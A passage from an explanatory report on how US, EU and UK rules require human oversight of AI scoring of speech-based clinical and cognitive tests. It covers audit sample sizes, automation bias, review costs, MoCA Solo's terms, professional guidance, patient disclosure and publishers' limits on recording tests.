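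Nevada and Utah passed narrower laws in 2025. Nevada limits mental health professionals mainly to administrative uses of AI and prohibits companies from claiming that their systems can provide mental health care. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they aren't human and restricts what companies may do with users' data.

### European Union

The EU has no equivalent of the US exemption for decision support. Under the Medical Device Regulation (2017/745), which has applied since May 2021, software is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosis, prediction, monitoring or treatment. Rule 11 puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. The class is IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

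Software that drafts a score for a clinician or gives a patient a screening result would therefore be at least class IIa. An independent organisation called a notified body has to assess the maker before the software goes on sale. Wellness apps with no medical purpose and scorers that researchers use only to study language aren't medical devices, but a study of a future medical device has to follow the rules on clinical investigations.

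The AI Act (2024/1689) classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body must assess it. The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep technical records, design it for human oversight, and use data that sufficiently represent the people the system will assess. A company that tested its scorer only on university graduates would struggle to defend its use on people who left school at 12. The Act doesn't apply to AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

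These duties are law but don't yet apply to medical devices. As adopted, the Act sets a starting date of 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest, and a month later it proposed that most high-risk requirements should not apply directly to medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime.

### United Kingdom

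Great Britain regulates medical software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces. The regulations take their risk classes from older European rules, so some diagnostic software remains in the lowest class, where the maker assesses its own product. The government plans to move more of this software into higher classes. Since June 2025, makers have had stricter duties to monitor devices on sale and report serious incidents. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

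The United Kingdom has no counterpart to the AI Act. In England, NHS safety standards require both the maker of health software and the organisation that uses it to keep a record of hazards and appoint a qualified clinician to oversee safety. Data protection law also gives patients rights when software makes a significant decision about them without meaningful human involvement. Those rights would probably apply if a clinic refused people a full assessment purely because of an automated score.

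### What the human must be able to do

Laws that require a "human in the loop" can mean quite different things. The most detailed is Article 14 of the AI Act. The maker has to design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly;
- remain aware that people tend to trust automated results too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
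- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

An overseer could override a speech test result by listening to the recording and correcting a count from 10 to 14. After a faulty update, the overseer could stop automatic scoring for every patient and return to scoring by hand. Article 14 doesn't require a clinician to approve every score. Article 26 makes the clinic responsible for choosing overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

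| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Understand | Override | Stop | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US decision-support exemption | Binding condition, with FDA guidance on how to meet it | Yes | Yes, by making their own decision | Not specified | Not for each score |
| US cognitive assessment aids | Binding | Through the label | Not specified | Not specified | A clinician orders the test |
| Illinois law | Binding | Implied by the duty to review | Implied by the duty to approve | Not specified | Treatment plans and recommendations |
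| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Adopted, not yet applicable to medical devices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not for each score |
| UK data protection law | Binding | Implied by "meaningful" involvement | Yes, when a patient contests a decision | Not specified | Not for each score |

The US exemption, unlike the others, doesn't require oversight. If a maker prevents clinicians from reviewing the basis for a score, its product loses the exemption and must follow the device rules, which may still allow it.

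At the advisory meeting, a committee member asked how regulators could stop companies from meeting such requirements with too few staff. Chase Chick, who runs a company whose app brings in licensed counsellors, replied that the rules would have to require enough professionals for the number of users and hold them accountable. None of the five rules in the table caps the number of cases one person may oversee.

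## What clinicians must check, and whether their review catches errors

Suppose a patient names 15 animals and the speech recogniser misses two of them. The clinician sees a transcript with 13 animals, each labelled "correct", and a total of 13. These are consistent, so the clinician approves the wrong score. The clinician could have found the mistake only by listening to the recording.

### Four ways to review scores

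| Form of review | What the reviewer usually sees | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every score | The transcript, the labels and the total | Words missing from the transcript |
| Reviewing flagged cases | Only the cases that the system picks out | Errors in all the other cases |
| Auditing a random sample | The recording and score of a few patients | Rare errors, and errors outside the sample |
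| Resolving disagreements | The items on which two scorers differ | Mistakes that both scorers made |

A clinician who checks every score against the transcript before approving it can find some errors, such as credit for "unicorn" in an animal-naming test or an examiner's question attributed to the patient. When a rating requires judgment, the reviewer needs the whole passage around each quotation, because a model can quote a patient correctly but misread what the words show. If the model predicts a diagnosis directly, the reviewer may have only that diagnosis to check.

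If a clinic reviews only patients who score below the cut-off, the review can remove unnecessary flags but can't find patients whose scores were wrongly raised to the cut-off or above. Suppose the cut-off is 14 on a test that asks patients to name animals. If a patient names 15 and the speech recogniser drops two, the score of 13 triggers a review that corrects the mistake. If another patient names 12 and the recogniser adds two, the score of 14 passes and no one reviews it.

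A clinic could instead review only the cases where the system is uncertain. This misses errors the system makes confidently, as when most of the configurations in Baihan Lin's depression study made the same mistake.

Resolving disagreements between scorers depends on how independent they are. Two language models that read the same transcript will both miss a word that the speech recogniser dropped, but a person who scores from the audio would catch it.

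An examiner in the room can check the transcript independently, with little extra effort, by making a tally mark each time the patient names an animal. If the tally shows 15 and the transcript contains 13, someone should listen to the recording. The examiner should compare the tally with the number of animals in the transcript, including repetitions, rather than with the final score, which leaves some of them out.

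### How many recordings to audit

If a share p of scores is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n scores contains no error is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of scores are wrong, a sample of 20 has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of containing no errors. A clinic that audits 20 recordings and finds no errors therefore has only weak evidence that the scores are accurate. It would need to audit 59 recordings to have a 95% chance of including at least one error.

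Those figures hold only if the auditor notices every error in the sample. If the auditor reads transcripts and can see only half of the errors, the visible error rate is 2.5%, and the sample must grow to 119. Listening to 59 recordings would probably take longer than reading 119 transcripts, but it would also reveal words missing from the transcripts.

An audit of 59 scores is too small to measure the error rate precisely. If it finds 3 wrong scores, the estimated error rate is about 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%, so the clinic would know that the system makes mistakes but not whether they are rare enough to tolerate.

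Random samples are especially poor at catching errors that mainly affect one group. Suppose that 5% of a clinic's patients speak a particular dialect, and that the system gets 20% of their scores wrong and everyone else's right. The overall error rate is only 1%. A random sample of 59 recordings would include about three speakers of the dialect, and it would contain no errors 55% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding an error, the clinic would need to check 299 random recordings, or 14 if it drew them all from speakers of that dialect.

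The clinic can draw such a sample only if it knows which patients speak the dialect, and it rarely knows in advance which group is affected. It could sample separately by dialect, first language, schooling and voice quality. To have a 95% chance of detecting a 5% error rate in each of five groups, it would need 59 recordings from each, or 295 in all.

### Do reviewers notice the errors they can see?

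Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it. Experiments on other clinical tasks, such as reading X-rays, have found that wrong computer advice can lead clinicians to make mistakes they would not have made alone. These tasks are only partly comparable to speech scoring, because a radiologist sees the original image, while a clinician reading a transcript sees evidence that software has already altered. Even a careful reader who resists automation bias cannot see a word that the software dropped.

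The studies closest to speech scoring don't measure how many errors reviewers catch. In Xu and colleagues' study, speech-language pathologists criticised some of Claude's grades, but nobody knew how many grades were wrong. Lenz and colleagues only simulated the second opinion in their study.

In *Exploring the Balance Between Innovation, Responsibility, and Human Judgment*, an interview article from the association of North American psychology licensing boards (ASPPB), psychologist Gabriel Cline describes an AI system that repeatedly produced incorrect test results. Cline recognised the error but, without professional knowledge, might have accepted the results. This is a single anecdote, so it can't show how often other psychologists would have noticed.

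Reviewers also make mistakes. Kleiman's human raters got about 5% of the Cookie Theft questions wrong. MoCA Cognition, which owns the MoCA, reports in *Training & Certification* that 33% of users were acceptably proficient before certification and 79% after completing the training once. The company has an interest in showing that its training works, but by its own figures about one in five trained users were still not acceptably proficient.

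A reviewer's mistakes matter most when the system is usually right. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scores are wrong, but only 10 of those errors are visible in the transcripts. A reviewer who notices 70% of the visible errors corrects seven. If the same reviewer wrongly changes 1% of the 950 correct scores, they add nine or ten errors, leaving slightly more wrong scores than before the review.

An experiment could measure both effects. Researchers would plant errors in a set of automated scores, some detectable from the transcript and others only from the recording. Half the clinicians would see the automated scores from the start, and the other half would see them only after scoring the recordings themselves. The researchers would record how many errors each group caught, how many correct scores it wrongly changed and how long it took. Planted errors would have to be about as rare as real ones, because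 reviewers who find a mistake in every fifth case are likely to become more suspicious than in ordinary work.

Until someone runs such an experiment, blind scoring is the safer design for an audit, because a reviewer who hasn't seen the system's answer can't be swayed by it. Blind scoring saves the reviewer no time, so a clinic would probably use it only for the recordings sampled for the audit.

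### What review costs

The next table uses the same invented set of 1,000 one-minute animal tests. It assumes that scoring a recording by hand takes 3 minutes, listening while following the transcript takes 1.5 minutes, and reading the transcript and labels takes 30 seconds. Of the 50 wrong scores, 40 come from missing words. The last column assumes a perfect reviewer and errors spread evenly across all scores.

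| What the clinic does | Time | Wrong scores corrected, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Scores every recording by hand | 50 hours | 50 |
| Listens to every recording with the transcript | 25 hours | 50 |
| Reads every transcript | 8 hours | 10 |
| Listens to the 200 scores nearest the cut-off | 5 hours | About 10 |
| Scores a random 59 by hand | 3 hours | About 3 |

Reading every transcript leaves at least 40 errors in place. Listening only to recordings with scores near the cut-off takes less time and corrects about as many errors as reading every transcript. Those corrections are also more useful, because even a small error near the cut-off can change the decision. However, this approach would miss the error if a healthy patient scored far below the cut-off because the recogniser left out half the list. A clinic should therefore also listen to the recording when a score seems surprisingly low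 for the patient.

The random audit is meant to show whether the system needs repair. It corrects very few errors directly, so it complements the listening but can't replace it.

A model saves clinicians less time on longer tasks, because checking its ratings can mean replaying the whole recording. A half-hour psychiatric interview takes half an hour to replay, and the clinician who conducted it has already heard the answers. That clinician could instead record their own ratings straight after the interview, compare them with the model's, and replay only the passages behind the differences. They would still miss any mistake that both they and the model made.

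Supervision can limit the saving from MoCA Solo, a tablet version of the MoCA in which an on-screen avatar gives the instructions and AI scores every task. MoCA Cognition's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 11 November, require staff to stay for the entire assessment, and a qualified professional or researcher must review and interpret every result before relying on it. The company's product page, *MoCA Solo*, nevertheless describes the test as self-administered with minimal supervision. The paper MoCA takes only about ten minutes, so most of the saving would have to come from the scoring or from letting a less specialised member of staff supervise.

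### What a clinician has to check in MoCA Solo

MoCA Solo users can prevent some scoring errors that the AI doesn't cause. The app uses the clinic's registered location to set the expected answers to questions about where the patient is. If a clinic moves the tablet to another city without updating the location, a patient who names the right city could lose a point. Wrong demographic details can also produce a wrong score.

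MoCA Cognition tells staff to confirm that the room is quiet and that patients have their glasses and hearing aids. Staff must also judge whether the patient made an effort, because the app doesn't detect this. The app stores speech recordings and images of drawings, so the professional reviewing the test can check more than the transcript.

The company has established the app's performance only in adults aged 50 and over and in English. It warns that the AI may be less accurate with background noise or with patients unlike those in its validation studies. The company may also retrain or replace the scoring models. Clinics should record the software version shown in the app with each score, so they can tell whether a change between visits coincided with an update.

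Professionals may not present an AI score as a human rater's, or change a score and present it as unaltered. A useful record would therefore contain the automatic score, any correction, the reason for the correction and the name of the person who made it.

The same agreement leaves most of the risk with the clinic. MoCA Cognition doesn't guarantee that its AI scores are accurate or match a human rater's. Where the law allows, it limits its liability to the greater of 100 Canadian dollars and the fees paid for the service over the previous 12 months.

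### What professional bodies ask for

Most available guidance covers AI in general or AI that writes notes and reports. Its common principle is that the professional remains responsible for the result.

The American Psychological Association's *Evaluation of an AI-Enabled Clinical or Administrative Tool* (2024) is a checklist for psychologists choosing a product, which the association calls a starting point. It covers clinical evidence, privacy, the use of data for training, and consent. It lists FDA clearance, a randomised trial, a study in ordinary practice and outside research on the general method as separate kinds of evidence. Separating the last from the others is useful for speech scoring, because a company could cite decades of research on verbal fluency without having tested its own scorer. But the checklist has no question about how often scores are wrong or whether errors are more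 common in some groups.

The association's later *Ethical Guidance for AI in the Professional Practice of Health Service Psychology* (2025) adds duties to protect patients' safety and privacy, promote equity and stay competent in using AI.

The Australian Psychological Society's *Using AI in psychological practice* advises psychologists to check a tool's output for accuracy, review and audit the tool regularly, and identify AI-produced content in the clinical record. Gemma Sharp, the lead expert on the society's guidelines, warns that tired or hurried clinicians may simply copy and paste what the AI produces.

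*Artificial intelligence in neuropsychological practice* (2026) advises neuropsychologists on privacy, billing and choosing tools. It deals mainly with AI scribes, language models and report writing, and is a journal article rather than a professional body's official position. *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence (AI) in psychological assessment* (2026) includes scoring among the existing uses of AI and raises concerns about confidentiality, transparency, test bias and data security.

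Clinicians describe similar needs. The three psychologists in the ASPPB article want enough training to recognise a wrong answer, and clear information about where patient data goes. Cline compares AI to a capable intern whose work needs checking, and uses only a closed system designed for health care. Alex Siegel, a psychologist and lawyer at the association, advises colleagues to document how they chose a product and how they use it. Siegel also reports that many licensing boards doubt they know enough about AI to write rules for it. These three people have ties to professional regulation and can't represent clinicians in general, and none of them was discussing speech tests specifically.

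### Telling the patient

Professional bodies agree more closely on disclosure. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA) says in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Considerations* that clinicians must tell clients when they use generative AI in a session. *APA Urges Caution About Incorporating AI Into Clinical Practice* advises psychiatrists to be open with patients about how they use AI, particularly if it acts in a "human" capacity.

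The APS guidelines go further and require psychologists to obtain written consent before they use AI that involves client data, influences clinical decisions or contributes to records. Clients can withdraw this consent, which must name the specific tool. Sharp finds that clients are often almost too willing to agree, so psychologists may have to slow down and explain where the data goes.

For a speech test, the patient needs to know that software will record and score their speech, who can listen to the recording, and how long the clinic or company will keep it. They should also know whether an examiner can score the test by hand if they refuse. A patient with memory problems may need to hear this again at the next visit.

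Reuse of recordings is likely to cause conflict. Sharp argues that a paying customer's data should not become training data, but MoCA Cognition may use original Solo recordings to improve its AI where the law and any separate agreement allow it. The clinic must tell patients about this use and obtain any consent the law requires. A clinic without a separate agreement can opt out, but only for data collected after the company confirms the request.

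### Who may give the test, and who may record it

MoCA Cognition has changed its training rules for the MoCA several times, and its pages still conflict. In a letter to users, the company announced that certification would become mandatory in September 2019, partly because patients and families had made legal threats. A December 2025 policy made certification optional for professionals who use only the total score for screening or referral, but the company's *Permission Form* still requires it of everyone who gives, scores or interprets the test.

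The more precise November 2026 terms make certification optional for health professionals who use the paper test only to decide whether to refer a patient, by comparing the total with a cut-off. Anyone who interprets the results, including the total, needs certification unless it isn't yet available in their language.

Using a general language model to score the MoCA also raises a licensing problem. MoCA Cognition requires written permission to incorporate the test into other software, and it bars users from benchmarking a competing AI model with scores or recordings from its digital products. The benchmarking ban could restrict independent comparisons between MoCA Solo and other scorers.

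Other publishers restrict the recording itself. Pearson, which publishes many psychological tests, sells its restricted tests only to qualified buyers and treats the questions and answers as trade secrets. In its *Legal Policies* (2021), Pearson says that recording a test without permission may infringe its copyright. It adds that recording may invalidate the norms, because they come from people tested under strict conditions. PAR, another American test publisher, also treats unauthorised audio recording, or sending test content through another medium, as infringement.

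In its *Co-Writing Assistant Frequently Asked Questions*, which covers report writing rather than scoring, Pearson says it cannot recommend uploading reports that contain test content to outside AI writing tools, because it can't verify whether those tools store the content or train on it. Pearson's own assistant drafts parts of reports inside its testing platform, and practitioners must check everything it writes.

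A court might not accept all of these publishers' positions, but they make automated scoring harder, because the speech recogniser needs the patient's voice and a reviewer needs a recording to find the words it missed. If a publisher refuses permission to record, a clinic could transcribe the speech live and delete the audio, but it would then lose the best way to check the transcript. Even live transcription might need permission, since it can send test content to another company. The clinic should settle with the publisher whether it may record or transcribe live before it buys a scorer, and keep scoring by hand any test it can't get permission for.
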